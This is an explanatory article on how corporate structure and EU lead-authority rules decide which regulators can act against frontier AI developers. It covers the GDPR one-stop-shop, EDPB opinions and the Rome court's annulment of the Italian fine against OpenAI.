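# Which Regulator Supervises a Frontier AI Developer: Corporate Structure and Lead-Authority Rules

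## What decides which regulator can act against an AI developer?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No single authority supervises everything such a company does. Data protection authorities, the European Commission, securities regulators and US state attorneys general each have authority over part of it. That authority often depends on where a particular company in the developer's corporate group is based, what that company does, or who owns it.

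OpenAI runs its business from San Francisco, and a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware controls it. But OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, lists the model's provider as OpenAI Ireland Ltd, with an address in Dublin. The model went on the EU market on 3 September 2026. If it harms a user in Lyon, authorities in California, Delaware, Ireland, France and Brussels may each have some claim to act, but over different companies and for different purposes.

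### Groups, entities and roles

"OpenAI" and "Anthropic" are names for corporate groups, which are sets of companies under common control. Each company in a group is a legal entity that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A subsidiary is an entity that another entity owns or controls. One of Anthropic's privacy notices lists eight entities, including Anthropic, PBC in San Francisco; companies in Ireland, France, Germany, Switzerland and Japan; and two with the nearly identical names "Anthropic Limited" and "Anthropic, Limited".

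The distinction matters because a group has no bank account and cannot appear in court. To impose a fine or an order, a regulator has to name an entity that owes the relevant duty and is under its authority. Some EU laws let a regulator count the whole group's turnover when it sets a fine, but the decision still names the company that must pay. A parent can make its subsidiary obey an order, but a subsidiary in Dublin cannot compel its parent. If the parent keeps the model and the engineers, the subsidiary may be able to do little more than stop offering the product.

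Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX), shows how narrow an order's target can be. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on the platform X to train Grok. It addressed the inquiry to X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company responsible for the data of X's European users, and limited it to data that company controlled. A different business trained Grok. That same month, the European addendum to xAI's privacy policy (xAI, 2025) named X.AI LLC, in the United States, as the company responsible for the data of people who used xAI's own Grok service. The DPC would need a separate legal basis to order X.AI LLC to do anything.

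In Europe, which regulator can act against an AI developer depends mostly on which entities hold two legal roles. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the "controller" is the entity that decides why and how personal data are processed. Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a model is the entity that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

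The words "or has it developed" allow a Dublin company to be the provider of a model that engineers in California built. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filled in the form that way. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU, to act on its behalf. Both developers enter "not applicable" in the field for a representative, and OpenAI explains that its provider is already in the EU.

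These are the companies' own statements. Nobody audits the summaries, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, a blog post based on a collection of them. The same caution applies to a privacy policy. A company can name a controller in its policy, but the legal test is which entity really makes the decisions, and an authority may check this rather than accept the company's wording.

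One company can also have different roles for different customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer privacy policies don't cover data the companies process on behalf of business clients. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* gives the example of an employer that provides its staff with Claude accounts and is therefore the controller. Two people who type the same question into Claude can thus have to complain about different companies, Anthropic if they used a personal account and their employer if they used a work account.

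### The facts on which jurisdiction rests

Five kinds of fact can give a regulator authority over a developer. They often point to different places.

A company's place of incorporation determines which corporate law governs it. Anthropic is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties. It is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter binds its directors to a stated public purpose. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the US public, that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Other developers have chosen other states. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract by which it took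 over xAI, lists SpaceX as a Texas corporation and xAI's parent as a Nevada one.

Where a company makes its decisions matters most in data protection. Under the GDPR, a company with offices in the EU deals mainly with one national authority, and the place where it makes its decisions about personal data determines which one. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) makes OpenAI Ireland Limited the controller for people in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). According to the policy, OpenAI processes their data on servers in the United States and elsewhere. The choice of authority depends on whether OpenAI's Dublin office makes the decisions about personal data, not on where the servers are.

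Having local users can be enough for a regulator to act, even if the developer has no local company. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in spring 2023 over suspected breaches of the GDPR (Mc Gowran, 2024, *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office*). OpenAI did not open its Dublin office until that September, but Italy's authority could act because people in Italy were using the service.

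The AI Act usually applies once a model or system is "placed on the market", which means first made available in the EU, wherever its developer is based. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, covers 80 published training summaries, including some from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. It also lists 46 models, many of them from Google, for which the researchers believe a summary is due but could not find one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summaries, a company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the result, and then has to describe the data it used for the modification.

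The legal form of a developer's owner also affects which officials can act. A nonprofit sits at the top of OpenAI, and because US attorneys general supervise charities, state officials have a say in how the company governs itself. Anthropic has no such owner, although it has an unusual trust of financially disinterested people who elect a majority of its directors. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). But a PBC is a for-profit company, and the status does not by itself give the official who oversees charities authority over it.

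Contract terms are not among these five because they can settle where a customer may sue but cannot choose a regulator. SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI) now offers Grok, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) send most disputes to courts in two Texas counties and disputes with Europeans to the courts of Ireland under Irish law. Parts of the same terms reflect this limit. Europeans keep the mandatory legal protections of the country they live in, and Australians are told how to complain to their own online safety regulator.

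### What a regulator can do once it has jurisdiction

"Supervision" can refer to the power to obtain information, to stop or change a model, or to impose a penalty. An authority may have one of these powers without the others.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can require AI developers to disclose information when they offer shares to the public. Because of its rules, people outside Anthropic can read that a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. SpaceX also had to tell investors about its legal exposure as it prepared its own share sale. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX listed the EU AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York among the risks to xAI. But the SEC can block only the sale of shares in this process. Anthropic may not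 sell any until its registration takes effect, but it may release any model in the meantime.

In 2023, Italy used the power to stop a service, and the European Commission has threatened something similar against X. The Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports that when the Commission opened an investigation into the roll-out of Grok on the platform, it said it would send information requests and conduct interviews or inspections, and might impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments". The Commission can therefore both investigate X and force it to change its service. But measures against X would not automatically cover the Grok app, which a different company offers under different terms.

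Maynard gives the maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. If the named provider is a subsidiary, whose turnover counts matters a great deal, since an Irish company's revenue can be very different from its group's. Fines also come after the event, so the power to halt a release is more important when a model might do serious and irreversible damage.

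Even an authority with all three powers can use them only within its own subject area. In February 2026 the DPC opened another inquiry into X, over sexualised deepfake images of real people that Grok had produced without their consent (AP, *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*, 2026). The GDPR allows the DPC to demand documents, order changes and impose fines where personal data are at stake, but the DPC would have little power to act if the same chatbot helped someone plan a cyberattack.

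### Where the developers have put their entities

The table shows where seven developers are placed. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rows draw mostly on documents from 2026, including SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026). The other four rows give each company's publicly known structure and user terms as of 2025, which may have changed since.

| Developer | Top parent | Entity that builds the models | Entity that contracts with EU users | EU establishment | Date and basis |
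|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (Delaware nonprofit) | Probably OpenAI OpCo, LLC (San Francisco) | OpenAI Ireland Ltd | OpenAI Ireland Ltd, Dublin | Parent: October 2025. Irish entity: OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC (Delaware) | Anthropic, PBC | Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Anthropic Ireland, Limited, Dublin; also French and German companies | Parent: Anthropic, October 2026. Irish entity: Anthropic, July 2026 |
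| Google DeepMind | Alphabet Inc. (US) | Google LLC (US) and DeepMind Technologies Ltd (UK) | Google Ireland Ltd | Google Ireland Ltd, Dublin | 2025 |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc. (US) | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd | Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd, Dublin | 2025 |
| xAI | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (Texas) | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (Nevada) | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC; for Grok on X, X's own terms apply | None named for the Grok app; X Internet Unlimited Company for Grok on X | Parent: SpaceX, June 2026. Terms: SpaceXSI, October 2026. Establishment: April 2025 |
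| Mistral | Mistral AI (France) | Mistral AI | Mistral AI | Mistral AI, Paris | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. (China) | The same company | The same company | None known | 2025 |

OpenAI's public policies do not identify the company that trains its models. It is most likely OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which is the data controller for users outside the EEA and Switzerland. The evidence for OpenAI's European contracts is an email to users, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*, in which OpenAI announced that its Irish company would provide ChatGPT to people in the EEA and Switzerland. For Anthropic, the evidence is a report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in which Anthropic names its Irish company as the provider of Claude.ai in the EU.

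OpenAI assigns British users to its San Francisco company, while Anthropic assigns them to its Dublin company, along with everyone in the EEA. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, dates Anthropic's clause to the version of 5 May 2026. The UK regulator keeps its authority over what happens to people in Britain in both cases, but the assignment changes which company it writes to.

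Mistral is the simple case because its parent, developer and contracting company are all in France. DeepSeek has European users but no known European company. Most of the other developers use a company in Dublin. Techzine's *OpenAI’s new Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns* describes making an EU entity the controller as a tactic that Apple, Google, Meta, TikTok and X had adopted before OpenAI. The Grok app is the exception among the American products. Its controller in the 2025 addendum was in the United States, although its sister company X has an Irish controller.

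## How does European data protection law pick one lead authority?

OpenAI made its Dublin company the controller for European users in order to put its GDPR compliance under one authority, Ireland's DPC, ITPro reported at the time. The GDPR's one-stop-shop rule allows this by letting one national authority, the lead authority, direct the cross-border cases against a company. The rule usually requires the company to make its decisions about personal data in the EU, and a developer that trains its models in California may not do so.

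The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, gave the reasons for the rule in its *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024). Lawmakers wanted authorities to apply the GDPR consistently across Europe and companies to have a single point of contact. The EDPB adds that the choice of authority matters in practice, because one close to the office that makes the decisions can question the people responsible, inspect the premises and address its order to someone able to carry it out.

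### From territorial reach to a lead authority

Article 3 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) determines whether the law applies. It covers processing connected with the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing happens. It also covers companies with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, or monitor their behaviour there. A developer that closed its Dublin office would therefore change only which authorities enforce the law.

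Under Article 55, each national authority has power on its own territory. Article 56 changes this for "cross-border processing". Under Article 4(23), a company's processing is cross-border if it takes place in connection with its establishments in more than one member state. It is also cross-border if the company has a single EU establishment but the processing substantially affects, or is likely to substantially affect, people in more than one member state.

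The number of people involved does not decide whether the effect is substantial, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2023). Authorities consider factors such as distress, discrimination, damage to reputation and the use of children's data. A chatbot that a company offers from Dublin to the whole EU would probably qualify if it sometimes invents facts about real people.

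When the processing is cross-border, the lead authority is the authority of the company's "main establishment" or "single establishment". For a controller with establishments in several member states, Article 4(16) defines the main establishment as the place of its central administration in the EU, unless another EU establishment decides on the purposes and means of the processing (why and how the company uses the data) and can have those decisions implemented. In that case, the other establishment is the main one.

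### How the authorities reach a decision

Suppose someone in Lyon complains to the French authority, the CNIL, about a developer whose lead authority is the DPC. The DPC directs the case and is the company's only official contact. The CNIL stays involved as a "concerned authority". An authority has this status if the company has an establishment in its country, if the processing substantially affects its residents, or if it has received a complaint.

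Under Article 60, the DPC must send the concerned authorities a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must show that the draft poses significant risks to people's rights. If nobody objects, the draft binds all the authorities. If the DPC accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.

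The EDPB then settles the dispute under Article 65. It has one month, or two if the matter is complex, to reach a decision by a two-thirds majority. If it misses that deadline, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks, and the chair breaks a tie. The DPC then has one month to issue a final decision based on the EDPB's. The DPC notifies the company's Irish office, and the company must comply in all its EU establishments.

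The other authorities can therefore overrule the lead authority on whether the company broke the law and whether the proposed remedy is adequate. But they cannot object until the lead authority submits a draft decision, which Article 60 requires only "without delay". The stages from referral to final decision take about three and a half months at most, while the investigation before the draft has no fixed time limit.

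### The test for a European headquarters

In October 2023 the CNIL asked the EDPB whether a European headquarters is enough to give a company a lead authority, or whether authorities need evidence that the headquarters makes the decisions about data. The EDPB answered on 13 February 2024, two days before OpenAI's switch to its Irish company took effect. An EU headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it decides the purposes and means of processing and has the power to have those decisions implemented. If the company makes those decisions outside the EU, it has no main establishment for that processing, so the one-stop-shop does not apply and any national authority may act on its own.

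The EDPB relied partly on the GDPR's drafting history. The European Commission's first proposal would have allowed a company to have a main establishment even if it made no decisions in the EU about data. Lawmakers deleted that provision without replacing it. Several governments preferred a more formal test based on where the company was incorporated, but the Council, which represents the governments, chose a test based on central administration.

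The authorities had earlier read the law less strictly. The EDPB's guidelines of March 2023 discuss a company that has offices in several member states but takes all its decisions elsewhere. They acknowledge that the GDPR has no solution for this case, then advise the company to designate an office that can implement the decisions and has enough assets to take liability for them. The 2024 opinion is hard to reconcile with that advice, because an office that only implements decisions fails the first half of the test.

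The company has to prove where it takes its decisions. It can point to its privacy policy and internal records of processing, but authorities may ask for more and may disagree with its account. The guidelines suggest checking, among other things, who gives final sign-off on the processing, where the directors responsible for it are, and which office has the power to have decisions carried out. Authorities that disagree about which of them is competent can ask the EDPB for a binding decision. Under Article 65, any concerned authority or the Commission can also refer a matter to the EDPB for a binding decision if an authority does not follow the EDPB's opinion.

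### One developer in three versions

Larch AI is a hypothetical developer based in San Francisco whose chatbot has users in every EU country. The table shows who could act on a complaint from France, depending on how Larch organised its European business.

| Larch's presence in the EU | Lead authority | Authorities that can act |
|---|---|---|
| No office | None | The CNIL on its own. Italy's Garante, Ireland's DPC and every other national authority can also act, each on its own territory |
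| A Dublin headquarters that decides how Larch uses Europeans' data, and a Paris sales office | The DPC | The DPC directs the case. The CNIL and other concerned authorities can object to its draft |
| Dublin and Paris offices that only sell, with all decisions taken in San Francisco | None | The CNIL, the Garante, the DPC and every other national authority, each on its own territory |

Without an office in the EU, Larch would normally have to appoint a representative there. This would give the authorities a contact, but having a representative does not bring a company into the one-stop-shop.

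If Larch's only EU office is a sales office in Dublin, it is harder to tell whether the Irish authority takes the lead. Article 56 also gives the lead to the authority of a "single establishment", and the definition containing the decision-making test covers only controllers with establishments in more than one member state. An annex to the EDPB's guidelines treats a company's only EU office as its main establishment "by logic", but the 2024 opinion expressly leaves the question open.

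If the single-office rule is read literally, Larch would have a lead authority while it had one sales office in Dublin, and would lose it by opening another in Paris. That fits badly with the EDPB's argument about proximity, since the sales staff in Dublin could not change how Larch handles data. Anthropic probably could not rely on the rule anyway, because its group also has companies in France and Germany.

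### Who decides how a model is trained?

The test for the main establishment applies separately to each kind of processing, and an AI developer does several kinds. It collects text about people from the web to train a model, processes what users type so that the model can answer, and may use those conversations for further training. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that makes decisions about its banking data in Frankfurt and its insurance data in Vienna. The authority in Hesse leads on the banking data and the Austrian authority on the insurance data. By the same logic, a developer's Dublin office could be the main establishment for its chat service but not for training.

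Critics of the Irish arrangement argue that the important decisions are made in the United States. The lawyer Maciej Gawronski (2023) made this case to Poland's authority in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, on behalf of the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik. He argued that OpenAI could not use the one-stop-shop, even though it already had an Irish unit, because its US company had developed ChatGPT and decided how it used data. He relied on the CNIL's 2019 decision to fine Google. The CNIL had acted without waiting for Ireland because it found that Google's Irish company had no decision-making power over the processing in question.

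OpenAI had not yet made its Irish company the controller when Gawronski filed the complaint in August 2023. But Olejnik thought the change would not settle the matter. He told ITPro that the US headquarters was "making the actual substantial decisions about the designs".

A developer can reply that the GDPR concerns decisions about personal data, which differ from decisions about model design. Its Irish company is the controller for the service that Europeans use. If that company decides whether European conversations go into training, how long to keep them and how to answer deletion requests, it may be making the decisions that matter under the GDPR, even if engineers in California carry them out.

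This reply is much stronger for conversations than for text from the web. A developer can separate European users' conversations from everyone else's and apply different rules to them. Web text about Europeans goes into the same training run as text about everyone else, and people worldwide use the resulting model. To claim Dublin as the main establishment for processing web text, the developer would need to show that its Irish office approves the use of the data and could refuse it. Listing the Irish company as the model's provider under the AI Act would not prove this.

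The Irish and American companies might also decide together, which would make them joint controllers. The EDPB takes the view that each joint controller needs its own main establishment, so the Irish company's would not count for its American parent. The DPC could then lead a case against the Irish company while other authorities acted directly against the American one. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2022) objected to this rule when it was a draft. It warned of fragmentation and conflicting decisions, and pointed out that the earlier guidelines had let joint controllers choose a single main establishment.

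### Two complaints in Austria

The privacy nonprofit noyb made the argument about American decisions in a complaint to the Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, on 29 April 2024. It filed the complaint against OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the San Francisco company, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him and, according to the complaint, OpenAI said it could neither stop the model from generating inaccurate information nor correct it.

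noyb asked the authority not to apply the one-stop-shop. Its case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the request had little effect. On 23 May the authority tried to arrange a settlement and announced that, if this failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland because OpenAI had its main establishment there. It asked noyb to clarify its request three weeks later. In September it concluded that the case did not fall under its sole jurisdiction, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC. The log still listed the case as pending a year and seven months after noyb filed it.

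The same authority took a different view of Microsoft. In June 2024 noyb complained on behalf of a pupil whose school used Microsoft 365 Education, and expressly named the American parent instead of the Irish subsidiary. Microsoft argued that the subsidiary handled the data on behalf of its customers and that the parent was only a subcontractor.

The Datenschutzbehörde's *Bescheid* (2025), its formal decision of 9 October, treats Microsoft's American parent company as a controller. The authority found that the parent had developed the product in the United States, where it also set company policy and made the fundamental decisions. It reasoned that the parent would naturally decide whether to bring a product to a market like the EEA, even if subsidiaries worked out the details. It then ordered the parent to give the pupil full information about the data the company had used for its own purposes.

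In a second case about the same software, the authority again rejected the argument that the Irish subsidiary was in charge (noyb, 2026). Much of this reasoning could be used against an AI developer. Models like GPT-6 Astra also come from the United States, and OpenAI's parent company presumably has at least as much say over when they reach Europe as Microsoft's parent company has over school software.

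But the decisions concerned cookies and a pupil's request for her data, so they do not settle the question for AI training. Austria may also have found it easier to keep the case because a public school and a ministry were involved, and Article 55 leaves processing by public authorities to the national authority. Microsoft appealed against the first decision in November 2025, according to noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*.

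Germany's authorities had earlier examined Microsoft's contracts for its office software. Their joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2022), described the Irish authority as the lead for Microsoft's Irish company. The German authorities supervised only the German customers. The German and Austrian positions can both be right, because the Germans were discussing the Irish company as a service provider under contract, while Austria acted against the American parent as a controller with purposes of its own.

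### When another authority may act first

Even if a developer has a lead authority, Article 56(2) lets another authority handle a complaint that relates only to an establishment in its own country or substantially affects people only there. The local authority must first inform the lead, which has three weeks to decide whether to take the case. If the lead takes it, the local authority can submit a draft decision, and the lead must take "utmost account" of that draft. This exception might cover a complaint about an AI product sold only in Portugal, but it would rarely cover one about a chatbot available throughout Europe.

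Under Article 66, a concerned authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can immediately adopt measures on its own territory for up to three months. For a lasting solution, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which needs only a simple majority and must come within two weeks. The authority normally has to show why the matter is urgent, but Article 61 removes that burden if the authority has asked another authority for help and has not received the required information within a month.

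A concerned authority also can't avoid these limits by going to court. In 2015 Belgium's privacy regulator sued three Facebook companies over the tracking of people's browsing, whether or not they had Facebook accounts. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, a Belgian appeal court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the case could continue, given that Facebook's Irish company was the controller. The Court's *Judgment in Case C-645/19 Facebook Ireland and Others* (2021) allows an authority that is not the lead to sue over cross-border processing only where the GDPR gives it power to decide the matter itself, as in local and urgent cases, and only if it follows the cooperation procedures. The Belgian regulator could continue its claims about conduct before the GDPR took effect under the older law.

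The judges also required the lead authority to cooperate sincerely with the other authorities and not ignore their views. They held that an authority using one of the exceptions can sue a company's local office, even if the controller is elsewhere in the EU, provided the processing is connected with that office's activities. Facebook's Belgian office met this condition because its activities were "inextricably linked" to the processing. A French or German sales office could therefore expose an AI developer to a lawsuit there, even if the developer really did make all its decisions about data in Dublin.

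## Can a developer change its regulator by opening a subsidiary?

The GDPR has no rule for a company that opens its first EU office while a national authority is investigating it. OpenAI did this during an investigation by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante later fined it €15 million, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine because the case had by then passed to Ireland.

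According to one Italian judge, a developer can change its regulator by opening a subsidiary, and the change can cover things the developer did before it had any office in Europe. But registering a company is not enough. Ireland's DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as an establishment almost eleven months after OpenAI incorporated it, and the outcome in Rome depended on the date of recognition.

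### From the launch of ChatGPT to the fine

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its formal decision in the case, puts the number of people potentially affected in Italy at 440.

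A company normally has 72 hours to report such a breach to the competent authority. OpenAI reported it to the DPC on 23 March, one day before it incorporated OpenAI Ireland Ltd. It later said it had been about to set up the Irish company and had assumed the DPC would pass the report on. The Garante, which learned of the bug from the press, replied that a company with no EU establishment has no lead authority. OpenAI should therefore have told every authority whose residents the bug affected.

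On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the order, subject to nine conditions. These included explaining publicly how OpenAI used personal data in training, letting people object, asking users their age and running an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante in advance. For the campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers without first agreeing the content, and the Garante objected strongly.

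Meanwhile the Garante was investigating what OpenAI had done before the ban. It sent questions in April and October 2023, and OpenAI took 45 days to answer each time. The Garante opened sanction proceedings on 26 January 2024, and the DPC formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment on 15 February.

The Garante continued its case. OpenAI argued, among other things, that the GDPR had not applied when it launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and began to apply only once Europeans discovered the service. The Garante answered that the GDPR's application depends on the provider's decision to offer a service, and that OpenAI had offered ChatGPT free to the whole world from the first day. On 2 November 2024, the Garante imposed the fine and ordered a new six-month information campaign.

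OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

### What the Garante kept and what it sent to Ireland

The Garante accepted that the DPC had become OpenAI's lead authority, but only for part of the case. It reasoned that OpenAI had no EU establishment until 15 February 2024, so before then each national authority was competent on its own territory. Those authorities could still punish breaches that had ended by that date, but cases about continuing breaches had to move to Ireland.

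| Alleged breach | When the Garante considered it complete | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing no legal basis for training before launch | 30 November 2022 | Garante |
| Failing to tell people how their data trained the models | 30 November 2022 | Garante |
| No age checks at sign-up | 30 November 2022 | Garante |
| Failing to report the data breach to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | Garante |
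| Failing to run the agreed information campaign | 15 May 2023 | Garante |
| Inaccurate statements about people in ChatGPT's answers | Still continuing | DPC |
| Relying on "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training | Still continuing | DPC |

Some of these dates are hard to defend. ChatGPT launched without an age check and still had none four months later, yet the Garante treated the breach as complete on the first day. When calculating the fine, it instead said the breach lasted from 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023 and ended because of the emergency order. Under either description the breach was over before February 2024, so the Garante could still have jurisdiction over it. But if the authority that investigated the breach described it in two ways, a company could hardly have predicted which regulator it would face.

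The split also divided related questions between the two authorities. The Garante would decide whether OpenAI had chosen a legal basis for training in time, and the DPC would decide whether that basis was valid. The Garante did not object to this, because it thought two authorities could each fine the same company for separate breaches as long as the penalties stayed proportionate.

### The EDPB's rule for companies that move

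Both sides relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). The French and Swedish authorities had asked the board when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They suggested several answers, including the arrival of a complaint, the start of an investigation and the final decision. The EDPB chose the final decision, so if a company's lead authority changes before then, the case moves to the new one.

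Under the rule, if a company moves its main establishment from one EU country to another, its pending cases move to the new country's authority. If a company closes its only EU establishment, every concerned authority regains full jurisdiction. If a company from outside the EU opens an establishment in an EU country during a case, "every pending proceeding" goes to that country's authority. The first authority's work remains valid, and the new lead authority can use its evidence. The first authority can also object to the new lead authority's draft decision if it still counts as a concerned authority.

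The EDPB chose this rule because an authority can enforce its decision more easily against a company with an office on its territory, and because the date of a final decision is easy to establish. The board also thought the rule would reduce the risk that two authorities would both claim the lead, or that none would. To prevent "forum shopping", or companies picking the regulator they prefer, it required a company to prove that its move was real and made with a lasting purpose, and it told authorities to check.

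The Garante relied on a paragraph about the opinion's scope, in which the EDPB had written that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing breach is one act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous breach is a series of similar acts. The Garante concluded that the transfer rule did not apply to breaches that had already ended.

### Why the court annulled the fine

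OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) decided only the first, on competence. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The judge, Damiana Colla, accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024. But the GDPR has no rule on a change of establishment during a case, so she treated the EDPB's opinion as authoritative guidance. She concluded that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish company.

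In her reading, the word "mainly" counted against the Garante because it meant that the problem arises most often with continuing breaches but can arise with others. A company can also move while an authority is still investigating conduct that has ended.

The EDPB's sentence supports the Garante's position a little more than the judge allowed. It goes on to explain that, for a change of establishment to matter, the infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time", which reads like a condition. But the explanation is poor, since the requirement is that the proceeding must still be running when the company moves, even if the breach has ended. The part of the opinion on new establishments contains no such limit on the infringements, so the judge probably had the better reading of the text as a whole.

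Some later evidence favours the Garante, but the court did not discuss it in its judgment. In April 2023 the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the taskforce used a footnote in its May 2024 report to call for transferring pending cases to the lead authority where the breaches were "continuing or continuous". The authorities knew OpenAI's situation when they used this narrower wording, but they did not write that cases about finished breaches should stay with the authorities already handling them.

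The judge's argument from legal certainty was stronger. If competence depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the breach in detail before it knew whether the authority had been entitled to investigate. Several authorities could also end up handling parts of one case, as happened here. The Garante's difficulty in dating the missing age checks supports her argument.

Both sides also invoked the legal maxim that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. The Garante applied the maxim to OpenAI's breach, while OpenAI applied it to the Garante's decision of November 2024. The judge found it irrelevant because only OpenAI's circumstances had changed, not the law.

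She found further support in the fact that other authorities had investigated the same matters and then sent their files to Ireland. This is weaker evidence, because an authority might give up a difficult case for practical reasons, and the judgment does not name these authorities or give their reasons.

The last part of the reasoning is odd. The Tribunale di Roma cited two rulings of Italy's supreme court, the Court of Cassation, in which the Garante's power to impose sanctions depended on there being a company or stable organisation in Italy. OpenAI had neither, but this was also true in January 2024, when the judge considered that the Garante had acted lawfully. If the Garante needed either one, it could not lawfully have opened the case.

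The judge treated the DPC's recognition as enough, without asking whether OpenAI's Dublin office made any decisions about personal data. The Garante had not disputed that the DPC was now the lead authority. The judge also classed OpenAI Ireland as a "single establishment", and the EDPB has left open whether the decision-making test applies to that category. An authority that wants to keep a case after a developer moves might therefore do better to challenge the establishment itself than to argue about when each breach ended.

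### Can anyone still punish the launch-period breaches?

The law professor Theodore Christakis and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the court removed the Garante's power without showing that the DPC had ever acquired it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. Christakis and Monga think the judgment may therefore leave nobody able to act, which they call an "enforcement vacuum".

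The wording of the GDPR supports them. A lead authority directs only cross-border cases, which by definition involve an EU establishment, and OpenAI had none in November 2022. On a literal reading, ChatGPT's processing was therefore not cross-border at that time, however many countries it affected. The EDPB applied the same logic to companies that leave the EU, writing that their processing can no longer count as cross-border.

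The Garante weakened its own position by classing OpenAI's processing as cross-border on the ground that it could affect people in several member states, without addressing the part of the definition about establishments. The judge quoted the full definition but did not apply it to the months before OpenAI had an Irish office.

The best argument that a new lead authority can rule on a company's earlier conduct starts from the EDPB's statement that a transferred proceeding "will continue" under that authority. When a company sets up in the EU during a case, the case must at least partly concern what the company did beforehand. If the new lead authority could not rule on that conduct, much of the transfer would be pointless. The EDPB also chose its cut-off partly to avoid having no lead authority.

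The law firm ADVANT Nctm similarly expects the DPC to examine the alleged breaches, writing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the case file "merely changes hands". OpenAI would also find it awkward to argue otherwise in Dublin, because it told the Rome court that only the DPC could establish and punish cross-border breaches.

This reply is convincing about what the EDPB intended. But neither the opinion, which is only guidance, nor OpenAI's earlier arguments can give the DPC a power that the GDPR withholds. If the literal reading of "cross-border" is correct, however, the lead-authority rule never covered the launch period, and the Garante should have kept authority over the breaches that had already ended. No authority would be competent only if one court read the rule broadly enough to exclude the Garante and another read it narrowly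 enough to exclude the DPC. That could happen, since the Rome judgment does not bind an Irish court.

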